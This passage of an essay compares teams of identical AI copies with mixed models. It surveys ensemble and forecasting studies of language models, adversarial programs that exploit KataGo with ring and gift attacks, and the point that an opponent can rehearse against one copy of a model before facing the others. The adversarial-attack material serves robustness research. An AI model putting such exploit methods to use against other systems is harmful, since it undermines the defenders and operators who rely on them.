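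Mixed teams could still gain something, up to the limit set by how often every model fails. On the mathematics problems, the best model scored 83.6 percent, but for 94.8 percent of the problems at least one model was right. To get that gain, a team must know which model to believe. On an easier set of questions, Chen tried four methods of sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. One method asked another model to choose, and that model sent every question to the strongest one. The best method captured 9 percent of the available gain.

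### Mixed and uniform teams in direct comparison

In experiments by Yang and colleagues, two agents with different models and different assigned personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician, matched sixteen identical agents. Matching a vote of sixteen copies took four agents when only the models differed and eight when only the personas differed.

The comparison favors mixing because the score for sixteen copies is an average over three teams, each made up of copies of a different small model. An operator who had to choose one model would choose the best. The experiment therefore shows that a mixture beats the average uniform team, but not that it beats the best one.

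In a method that became popular in 2024, several models write responses and another model combines them. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) found that this beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AlpacaEval, a test in which a model compares written responses with a reference. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, repeated the experiment but took all six responses from the strongest of the six models. The combined response won 65.7 percent of comparisons, against 59.1 percent for the mixture and 53.1 percent for the strongest model alone.

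The five weaker models had won between 25 and 44 percent on their own, so mixing them in gave the combining model much worse responses to work from. Li and colleagues tested different mixtures on three other tests and found that higher quality and greater variety in the responses both helped, but quality mattered more.

Li and colleagues also tried a Llama and a Qwen model that each scored about 66 percent on a general knowledge test. Six Llama answers combined scored 71.3 percent, six Qwen answers 69.0 percent, and three of each 70.7 percent. In this case, mixing was better than choosing the wrong model but not better than choosing the right one. In another test, they first combined thirty Qwen answers and then added a second model. Adding the Llama model raised the score by about 2 points, while adding a model about 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

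Chen matched accuracy more carefully and found a clearer gain from mixing models. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from the best model, compared with 0.42 across six models of similar accuracy. With three answers on each side, the mixture scored 2.7 points higher on average, and it scored higher in all 60 of Chen's splits of the data. On competition mathematics, where the different models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models without matching accuracy, a trio's vote on hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member.

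Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the largest number of mixtures. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 percent less error than the average for teams of copies of each model, but it was not reliably better than copies of its best member. None of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat copies of the most accurate model. Among mixtures of five models, the members' average accuracy almost completely determined the team's error, and the correlation between their errors hardly mattered.

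Different models may be more useful for choosing among answers than for producing them. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one Qwen model answer each problem twelve times, then chose among the answers in two ways. The first was a vote among the twelve. The second had four models from different companies solve the problem separately and chose the answer that most of them reached. On 674 olympiad problems, the vote was right 65.4 percent of the time and the four models' choice was right 72.6 percent of the time. At least one of the twelve answers was right on 79.1 percent of the problems. On graduate-level science questions, the gain from using the four models was too small to distinguish from chance.

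Some of Liu's gain may come from including models stronger than the Qwen model, although Liu also reports an advantage when accuracy was matched. The method fails when all four models give the same wrong answer, which happened on 0.4 percent of one set of mathematics problems, 3 percent of the science questions, and 14 percent of questions in a broad knowledge test.

### Forecasting crowds

Forecasting is closer to strategic judgment than answering exam questions is, because the forecaster has to answer before the outcome has happened. Forecasts also show how hard it is to measure shared error. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2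 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The contrast is probably overstated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the questions resolve yes and two forecasters give unrelated probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.99. The high figure therefore partly reflects how poorly the models predicted the outcomes.

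Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested which five forecasts were best to average. They used 113 Metaculus questions and five models with access to news gathered for each question. The best combination was two forecasts from an open model that they had trained further for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

Grok 4 was the hardest member to replace, although it ranked only third when forecasting alone. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50 percent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

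These gains are small, and Aitchison and colleagues give no margins of error. They also chose the best team using the same 113 questions on which they scored it, which favors teams that got lucky on those questions. They allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so a team of five copies could not have won. A separate analysis without that limit also favored mixtures, but most of the gain came from adding the specially trained model. Mixing only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points.

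Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found that a plain average of 15 models' forecasts did worse than always answering 50 percent. On 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold that were settled after every model's training had ended, the average had a mean squared error of 0.313, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. The models had no access to news, which made the task much harder than Aitchison and colleagues' version.

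Douven then used 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, and the weighted combination scored 0.241. The weights depended more on how different a model's errors were from the others' (a correlation of 0.48) than on its accuracy (−0.08), though with only 15 models even the larger figure could be due to chance. Nine models received negative weights, so the combined forecast fell when they gave a high probability. A poor forecaster can improve a crowd if its errors are consistent and unusual, but only after someone has studied its record. Market prices from the time each model's training ended still had, on average, about half that model's squared error.

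### What different models buy today

Whether to mix models depends first on how close they are in ability. An operator with one clearly superior model will usually do better with copies of it, because weaker models add more errors than they help correct. With several comparable models, mixing seems to raise accuracy by a few percentage points on questions with known answers, and it protects against having chosen the wrong model.

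Most of the benefit of mixing models comes from the first few. The error specific to each model is divided by the number of models, so mixing four equally good ones removes three-quarters of it. An operator with a thousand copies could therefore get most of the benefit by running 250 copies of each of four models. If the correlation between different models is 0.42, as in Chen's matched group, three models are equivalent to 1.6 independent judgments, ten are equivalent to 2.1, and no number of models is equivalent to more than 2.4. By the same formula, repeated answers from Chen's best model are equivalent to at most 1.25.

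A group of identical copies is worth very few independent judgments, and mixing different models about doubles that number. A group of people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 could be worth up to five independent judgments, and they would still share many errors. Copies fall short of such a group mainly because current models resemble one another, and replacing copies with different models removes only part of that resemblance.

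## Exploits against superhuman Go programs

Researchers who study the board game Go have trained an opponent to find situations that one program handles badly. None of the tests described so far targeted a particular model's weaknesses in this way. The Go program plays far better than any human, so a general lack of skill can't explain its losses.

### The game and the program

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying all its liberties. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

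Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally a group joins with itself to form a ring with enemy stones inside. If the enemy also surrounds the ring from outside, the ring's owner must break out or capture enemy stones before the ring's liberties run out. A player with a few months' experience can often see the danger.

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest freely available Go program when the attacks began. Its neural network estimates which moves are best in a position and how likely each player is to win. KataGo then searches by trying possible continuations, applying the same network to the resulting positions, and picking the move that leads to the best results. The more positions it examines, the better it plays. Without search it is about as good as a weak professional, and when it examines more than about 128 positions per move it is better than any human.

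KataGo played about 57 million games against itself, and its network learned from them to predict which moves the search would choose and who would win.

### Training an opponent against a frozen program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's weights and gave the adversary a much smaller network that started with random weights. The adversary played many games against KataGo but trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. A program trained by self-play predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the adversary predicted them with KataGo's network.

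A new adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, so Wang and colleagues trained it against increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish versions from throughout its training. The adversary started against an early, weak version and moved to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest version, Wang and colleagues increased the number of positions KataGo examined, up to 131,072 per move.

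The attack required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this ability. The adversary played about a million games, fewer than 2 percent as many as KataGo had played in training, and used about 14 percent as much computation.

Its first successful strategy took much less computation to train, 0.13 percent of the amount used to train KataGo. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed because it appeared to be far ahead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules that KataGo was trained and configured to use, the scattered stones stopped much of its area from counting, so the adversary won 99.9 percent of the games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning after its last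 move was always above 99.5 percent, but KataGo won only three of them.

This pass attack stopped working when KataGo examined 32 or more positions per move. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But in some positions passing is the best move, and there the patched program had to play on and lose stones. One later adversary learned to set up those positions. Another, trained from scratch against the patched program, learned to exploit a far more serious weakness that the unpatched program shared.

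### The ring attack

The adversary begins with poor moves, and within ten moves KataGo's estimated chance of winning can exceed 90 percent. The adversary then places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo usually has simple ways to save the ring, but its estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captures the ring.

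The adversary won all 1,048 games when the patched KataGo played without search, and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when the ordinary version examined 4,096 positions per move. It won 82 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move, and 72 percent of 50 at ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million positions per move, each its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all five, even after examining a billion positions.

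Search helps KataGo because it lets the program look ahead to the capture, where the outcome depends on the rules and not on the network's judgment. But an adversary can set traps that take more moves to end in a capture. When KataGo searched little, its decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. When it examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won with traps that took an average of 8.4 moves.

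Although it beats KataGo, the adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a beginner's ranking. An amateur can beat the adversary but would lose to KataGo without knowing the adversary's strategy. The strategy is an exploit because it succeeds through a specific weakness in KataGo, not through better play.

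Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. He then won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### Other programs have the same weakness

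Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary also modeled its opponents' replies with KataGo's network, so it kept predicting the wrong moves.

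Pelrine, who could adapt his play, beat Leela Zero when it was examining 100,000 positions per move. Other people have used the ring attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also lists Golaxy as vulnerable. Different teams trained these programs separately, but with similar methods and the same general type of network.

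### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness and trained a new adversary against each repaired program.

The first was to train on examples of the attack. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and he later raised the share. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it then won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

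Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version, which had received about three times as much of this training. They found a new form of the ring attack and a different attack, which they called the gift attack. In the gift attack, the adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because a rule of Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. This saves a group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise have died, and KataGo loses the game.

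Wu then added both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 version, the new ring attack's win rate at 4,096 positions fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack's fell from 91 percent to zero at 512 positions. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older adversary further, using less than 1 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It learned to build a larger ring and won 75 percent of its games at 4,096 positions.

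The second defense automated this cycle of attack and repair. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the repaired KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95 percent of games when it searched 256 positions per move. But the ninth adversary still beat the final KataGo, and so did a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. The new adversary's ring included loose connections that it could threaten to cut, and it left many of its own stones open to capture. KataGo would protect a connection when it should have captured one of those stones.

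The third defense changed the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighboring areas, and Wu had suggested that such a network might not recognize a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program from scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of the best humans when it examined at least 32,768 positions per move, but ring attacks beat it too.

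| Program attacked | Attack | Positions per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
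| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary's ring | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary's ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with loose connections | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with loose connections | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Deeper search weakened every attack and nearly eliminated the one that relied on loose connections. The defenses also made successful attacks harder to find. But no defense stopped the ring attack at 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman.

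Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' experiments, their measure of the adversary's chance of success was 70 percent for a convolutional network and 24 percent for the mixed one. However, they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the other defenses failed when researchers trained new adversaries against them. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of flaws in such programs.

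### Why self-play left the gap

In theory, idealized self-play in a game like Go leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. If a weakness appears, the program learns to exploit it against itself and then to defend against it. Actual self-play trains the program only on positions it happens to reach, and these rarely contain rings of stones.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defense experiments, Wu explains why a small number of examples isn't enough. Rings differ in size, number of liberties, whether the stones inside can survive, and many other ways. There are so many combinations that learning some of them does little to help with the rest. What the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups doesn't seem to carry over to rings either. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of these flaws more or less by accident and keep using them, leaving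 many others undiscovered.

Wu explains the gift attack differently. The arrangement of stones it uses often occurs in ordinary games, where it is harmless, and the rule against repeating positions almost never affects the result. When he changed which version of that rule applied in the gift positions, the network's predictions did not change. It had apparently learned a generalization that is nearly always true without learning the exception.

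Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes, because an opponent that is equally strong and reasons the same way gives a program little reason to explore. In an experiment that supports this, they started an adversary from a copy of KataGo's own weights and trained it to beat KataGo. Its win rate did not improve over 50 million training steps, whereas their other adversaries had made clear progress by that point. They can't rule out that it would have improved eventually, but over that training period the superhuman copy was a worse starting point for finding KataGo's weakness than an untrained network.

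Tseng and colleagues tracked the transformer program and a small convolutional program during self-play training, and both became more vulnerable to the ring attack as they grew stronger. A very early version of KataGo resisted some attacks, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. Stronger versions had learned to avoid these moves.

Self-play can't be the whole explanation. Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network was still vulnerable. Rings are rare in human games too, so the main problem may be that the network saw too few examples. Self-play may make this worse, because a program that evaluates rings poorly is unlikely to build or attack them.

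### What happened to copies and to different programs

The experiments support the claim that an opponent can exploit the same weakness in every copy. KataGo's search involves some chance, so its games vary, but it still lost all 1,048 games it played without search. A group of KataGo copies voting on each move would presumably have lost too, because nearly all of them would have judged the ring safe.

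The Go results give less support to the idea that a variety of programs would have been much safer. The separately trained programs also misjudged rings of stones, and they shared other weaknesses. The transformer program lost a game to a professional, Ryan Li, who played a notoriously difficult opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. Early versions of KataGo had also misplayed that opening until Wu added examples of it to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer program without those examples, and it developed a similar weakness despite having a different kind of network.

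Even so, the same adversary had much more trouble beating different programs. The gift adversary won 91 percent of its games against the version of KataGo it had trained against, but none against the 2022 version or the transformer, even when they examined only four positions per move. The adversary that won 65 percent against the December 2023 version won 5 percent against the program produced by the nine rounds. In the other direction, the ninth adversary still won 36 percent of its games against the December 2023 version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. A mixture of programs would therefore give some protection against an attack tuned to one of them, provided that the attacker didn't know which program it was facing. It would protect much less against a person who understood the general idea and could adjust.

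Ordinary human players have the judgment that KataGo lacked. Tseng and colleagues estimate that amateurs could make the right defensive move against their attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the stones inside the ring. In the earlier comparisons of language models, adding a weak member to a team often lowered the team's accuracy, but even a very weak adviser would have helped KataGo, because the adviser's mistakes would have been so different from KataGo's.

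But the team would also have needed a way to decide when KataGo should follow the amateur's advice, since that advice would be worse than KataGo's own choice on almost all other moves. Tseng and colleagues' definition of human-level robustness assumes an all-knowing observer who decides when the human should take over. Without that observer, the team has the selection problem again, and KataGo's confidence in its own position would have been a poor guide to when it needed help.

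### How far the case applies to other copies

KataGo's weights never changed during a match and it kept no memory of earlier games, so it could lose the same way repeatedly. A person who lost once to a ring attack would be suspicious of the next ring, and a one-sentence warning is enough to save a human novice. Copies of a language model could at least read a note about the attack. KataGo can't use written advice, so it needed months of further training, and a different ring could still beat it.

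The amount of computation used in the nine-round experiment suggests that copies able to repair themselves quickly might do fairly well. Training all nine defenders took 282 days on a single graphics processor, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114 days, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think the balance favors the attacker, because new attacks kept succeeding with a small fraction of the computation used to train KataGo. Which consideration matters more depends on how much harm a single loss does, since a group that loses a decisive conflict may not get the chance to learn and try again that a Go program has.

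The adversary also had a million practice games and unlimited use of KataGo's network, far more than real opponents usually get. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before they did. Once the adversary had found it, Pelrine needed only the game records to learn the attack, and he could then beat programs whose networks he had never used. An opponent could therefore practice an attack on a public model and use it against a related private one. However, some attacks were hard to copy by hand. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one of the later ring attacks at 512 positions per move, and he never managed the gift attack at 256 or more.

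KataGo also chooses its moves without considering why its opponent is playing strangely. The adversary gave up most of the board and spent a hundred moves surrounding a group, which might make a human strategist wary. A general-purpose AI could consider what the opponent was planning, which might be the most important difference between the two cases. But it would still have to find the danger, and KataGo's own estimates gave almost no warning until the group was lost.

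In other respects, Go should be easier to defend than most real contests. The adversary can only place a stone or pass, the rules are complete and public, and KataGo plays far better than humans. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly for these reasons. An opponent in a negotiation or a cyberattack can act in many more ways, so it has more unusual situations to search through.

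## Opponents who can study one copy

An opponent who can run one copy of a model can rehearse against all the others. They can try the same approach a thousand times, change one detail at a time, and keep whatever works. The practice copy returns to its starting state after every session, so it doesn't adapt to the attempts, and neither do the copies the opponent will later face. Preparing for a human adversary is much harder. A general can study an enemy commander's past battles, but there may be only a dozen of them, and the commander may have changed since the last one.

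How much the rehearsal helps depends on how accurately the opponent guesses the setup. In the real contest, the copies may have different instructions, notes from earlier encounters or more time to think, and any of these could spoil a plan that worked in rehearsal. But the copies will have the same weights. With language models too, an input that makes one instance misbehave tends to work on other instances of the same model.

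### Predictable and random play

Matching pennies is a game in which being predictable puts a player at a disadvantage. Two players each put down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice. If the pennies match, the first player takes both, and otherwise the second player does.

Suppose the first player is a model that chooses heads 60 percent of the time. An opponent who knows this always plays tails, wins about 60 rounds in 100 and ends up about 20 pennies ahead. Finding the bias takes about a hundred rounds, since a fair player would choose heads 60 or more times in 100 rounds only about once in 35 tries. A human player might notice the pattern during those rounds and correct it. With a model, the opponent can play those rounds in private against one copy, then win pennies from a thousand other copies with the same bias.

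If the model chooses heads exactly half the time, no strategy gains anything against it on average. This is true even if the opponent has the model's weights, as long as the random numbers behind each choice stay hidden. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player game with a finite number of strategies where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a mixture of strategies that guarantees a certain average result, even against someone who knows the mixture. If identical copies all used the right mixture, an opponent who studied one of them would gain no advantage against the others.

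However, randomness only helps among the options that a policy considers. Suppose a defender has one garrison and two roads to guard, and an attacker gets through by taking the unguarded road. Guarding each road half the time limits the attacker to a 50 percent chance. Now suppose there is also a river crossing that the defender wrongly believes is impassable. A sound policy would guard each of the three routes a third of the time, and the attacker would get through two times in three. If the defender keeps choosing at random between the two roads, the attacker can cross the river and succeed every time. A thousand copies of the defender could each choose independently, but they would all leave the crossing open. KataGo's search also involves some randomness, but it was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

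In Go, unlike in matching pennies, both players see the whole board and take turns, so perfect play needs no randomness. A perfect player could publish its replies to every possible move in advance and still do just as well. Predictability hurts a Go player only when the predictable moves include mistakes. Wars and negotiations involve both hidden choices and long sequences of moves, so copies would need to randomize well and avoid serious mistakes.

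### One flaw in many defenders

Suppose an attacker has probability q of finding an exploit against any given design. The attacker can then exploit all N defenders with probability q if they are identical, or q^N if their flaws are independent. The table shows the case of eight defenders with q at 10 percent.

| Defenders | Chance that all eight fall | Chance that at least one falls | Expected number that fall |
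|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies of one design | 10% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Four copies each of two designs | 1% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Eight independent designs | 1 in 100 million | 57% | 0.8 |

The expected number of losses is the same in every row, because each defender falls with probability q whether or not the defenders are identical. But identical defenders are far more likely to all fall or all survive.

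Whether identical or varied members are safer depends on whether the group can survive the failure of one. Eight power stations that can cover for one another should have different designs, but eight conspirators who share a secret are safer as copies, because any one of them could ruin the plan by talking. The secrecy Bostrom expects from a group of perfectly loyal members would therefore benefit from uniformity, provided the shared design had no exploitable flaw.

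The table assumes that the attacker puts the same effort into each design. But an exploit that works on eight defenders is worth more than one that works on a single defender, so a rational attacker would concentrate on a shared design. Suppose the attacker makes eight attempts, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success. If the eight defenders have different designs and the attacker tries each once, the attacker defeats 0.8 defenders on average. If they all share one design, the attacker has a 57 percent chance of defeating all eight, and the average rises to about 4.6.

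A shared design also lets defenders concentrate their effort. Eight teams that would each have to find the flaws in their own design can instead work together to search one design much more thoroughly. Sharing a design is therefore a good choice if the defenders expect to find its flaws before an attacker does.

Different designs may also share flaws, as the ring attack showed. If half of the 10 percent risk comes from a flaw common to every available design, adding more designs cannot bring the chance of losing all eight defenders below 5 percent.

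### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo's first move. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, estimates that the handicap was worth about 18 points.

The time limits also favored Shin. According to the sports daily 일간스포츠's *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (2026), he had five hours per game plus a 30-second countdown, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The organizers also barred KataGo from computing during Shin's turns and, Morse says, reduced the effect of some features that make it more aggressive in handicap games.

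KataGo is free to download, so Shin could practice against the program he was going to face. Before the match he had never beaten an AI in practice with two stones, only with three, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). He lost the first game badly. The third move of the game, by KataGo, was rare, and Shin said afterward that it had wiped out all his preparation and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. Morse thinks KataGo would almost never play this move in its ordinary settings, though its search is slightly random. An unusual move can hurt a well-rehearsed opponent even if it is not especially good, because it leads to positions they have not studied.

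Shin's rehearsal worked better in the second game. He chose the Flying Dagger, the long opening that Ryan Li had used against the transformer program. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that a long set sequence fills much of the board early and leaves KataGo less room to catch up. Morse says that Shin had memorized the correct replies by studying KataGo. The program could not account for this, because it evaluates a complicated fight as if its opponent had to work out every move during the game. Shin later survived a dangerous fight and won by 4.5 points.

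In the third game he avoided fighting, built up territory, and won by 11.5 points. Morse describes him as giving up small parts of his lead in return for a simpler position. His handicap gave him a starting advantage of about 18 points, and KataGo gained back roughly 14 of them in the second game and 7 in the third. Without the handicap, he would probably have lost the second game, and the third would have been close at best.

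These wins came from good play with a handicap, helped by preparation, and not from an exploit. A memorized opening would work against strong human players too. Morse says that the ring attack was "not at all part" of the wins. In an interview with 김 (2026), *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, Shin said that he did not think he had beaten the AI and that games without a handicap were still out of reach. But he had become convinced that he could narrow the gap, and he thought of AI as something to understand rather than imitate.

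Exploiting a blind spot helps a player much more than studying a copy to play good moves against it. That kind of study brought Shin, perhaps the strongest human player ever, closer to the program, but he still needed two extra stones to win. Pelrine, a far weaker amateur, gave KataGo nine extra stones and won with the ring attack, though against an earlier version.

### Earlier public matches

The best-known human win came ten years earlier, in 2016. The Korean professional Lee Sedol lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind. In *8 years later*, Lee admits that he had underestimated it. In the fourth game, his 78th move, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones, led the program into a series of poor moves, and it resigned.

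Lee played without a handicap and had no copy to practice on. He could study only the games he had already lost and a few published ones. Calling this win an exploit would be a stretch, because although his move exposed a specific weakness, he found it during a game and could not check that it would work again. He lost the fifth game. An opponent with a copy could have replayed the position many times and learned which features caused the program's errors.

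Opponents had more chances to learn against OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases, and neither team can see the whole map. A copy of the same neural network controlled each of OpenAI Five's characters. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, under rules that limited the choice of characters. A few days later, OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days.

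OpenAI's paper on the system reports that it won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The 42 losses were to 29 teams, one of which won ten games in a row. If every team had had the average chance of winning, about 0.6 percent, two straight wins would happen about once in 30,000 attempts, so luck can't explain a streak of ten. It is more likely that a few teams had found a repeatable weakness than that they were simply much better than average, because the best team in the world had just lost to it twice.

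A clearer example is an earlier OpenAI program that played Dota one against one. It beat several leading professionals in August 2017, then lost to members of the public who found tricks against it. One trick was to attack the minor soldiers that fight for each side as soon as they appeared, then lead them on a chase around the map. The program had no effective response, and its defenses gradually fell. This was an exploit in the strict sense, since a competent human opponent would have punished it.

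These results count both for and against the claim that identical copies are weak opponents. Five copies coordinated well, beating world champions and nearly every other team that played them. The teams that did beat them could keep winning because the copies did not learn from one game to the next.

### Training against purpose-built opponents

DeepMind tried to find such weaknesses in its program AlphaStar before human players did. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player manages an economy and an army and sees only part of the map. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each, using a different version for every game. One of them, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, beat another version live in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a small force to the edge of its base, and each time the program pulled its army back to defend and then sent it out again. That version also saw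 less of the map at once than the earlier ones, which may help explain his win, but he clearly found a mistake that the program kept repeating.

For the final system, which DeepMind described in *Nature* later that year, the developers trained a league of programs. Three main agents, one for each of the game's factions, learned by playing against every program in the league, including older versions. Three "main exploiters" trained only to beat the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would beat the league as a whole. When an exploiter succeeded, its strategy stayed in the league and the main agents had to learn to defend against it. The developers then often reset the exploiter to an earlier network that had learned from human games, so that it would search for new strategies.

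Tseng and colleagues found that an adversary starting from KataGo's own weights made no progress against KataGo, and AlphaStar's exploiters did not start as copies of the agents they attacked. An opponent with different habits, or at least different goals, is apparently better at finding a weakness that copies share.

AlphaStar's main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players on the public ladder. But they played anonymously, and most opponents had little chance to study them. The results show that the league produced strong play, but they leave open whether a determined opponent with a copy could have found a weakness. In Go, KataGo was still vulnerable to a tenth adversary after nine rounds of repair by a similar method.

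### Secrecy, access and updates

A developer can keep the weights secret, limit who may use the model, and watch for customers who ask the same kind of question thousands of times. Limits on use would have slowed an adversary like the one that needed about a million games to learn to beat KataGo. But a commercial model has many customers, some of whom may work for an opponent, and a related public model may share its weaknesses. A model that few outsiders can test may also keep its flaws for longer, because fewer people report them.

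Cryptographers face a similar problem, so they design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. In matching pennies, the random numbers serve as the key, so a model that randomizes properly can stay unpredictable even to an opponent who has stolen its weights. But secret random numbers don't help when every copy overlooks the same unguarded river crossing.

One advantage of identical copies is that a single repair can reach all of them at once, which helps most when attacks arrive one at a time. If an opponent can defeat a hundred copies an hour and a repair takes three hours, a group of a thousand loses 300. If the opponent attacks them all at once, the speed of the repair makes no difference.

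Repairs can also be incomplete. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, says that after retraining, the program correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Professionals have disagreed about how much of the weakness is left. Morse says that the obvious attacks no longer work. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that people can now beat the top programs by playing deliberately foolish, chaotic moves. Both claims are consistent with Wu's account, since a program can resist every familiar version of an attack and still lose to a new one.

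### The comparison with identical software

Computer security has decades of experience with identical defenders. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called Slammer attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Later that year, seven security specialists led by Dan Geer argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had made the world's computers a monoculture, like a field planted with a single crop, where one flaw could cause failures everywhere.

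Faster updates have reduced the danger from known flaws, but an operator who can repair every copy in a minute can also break them all that quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. Sending each update to a few copies first would limit the damage but leave the rest exposed for longer.

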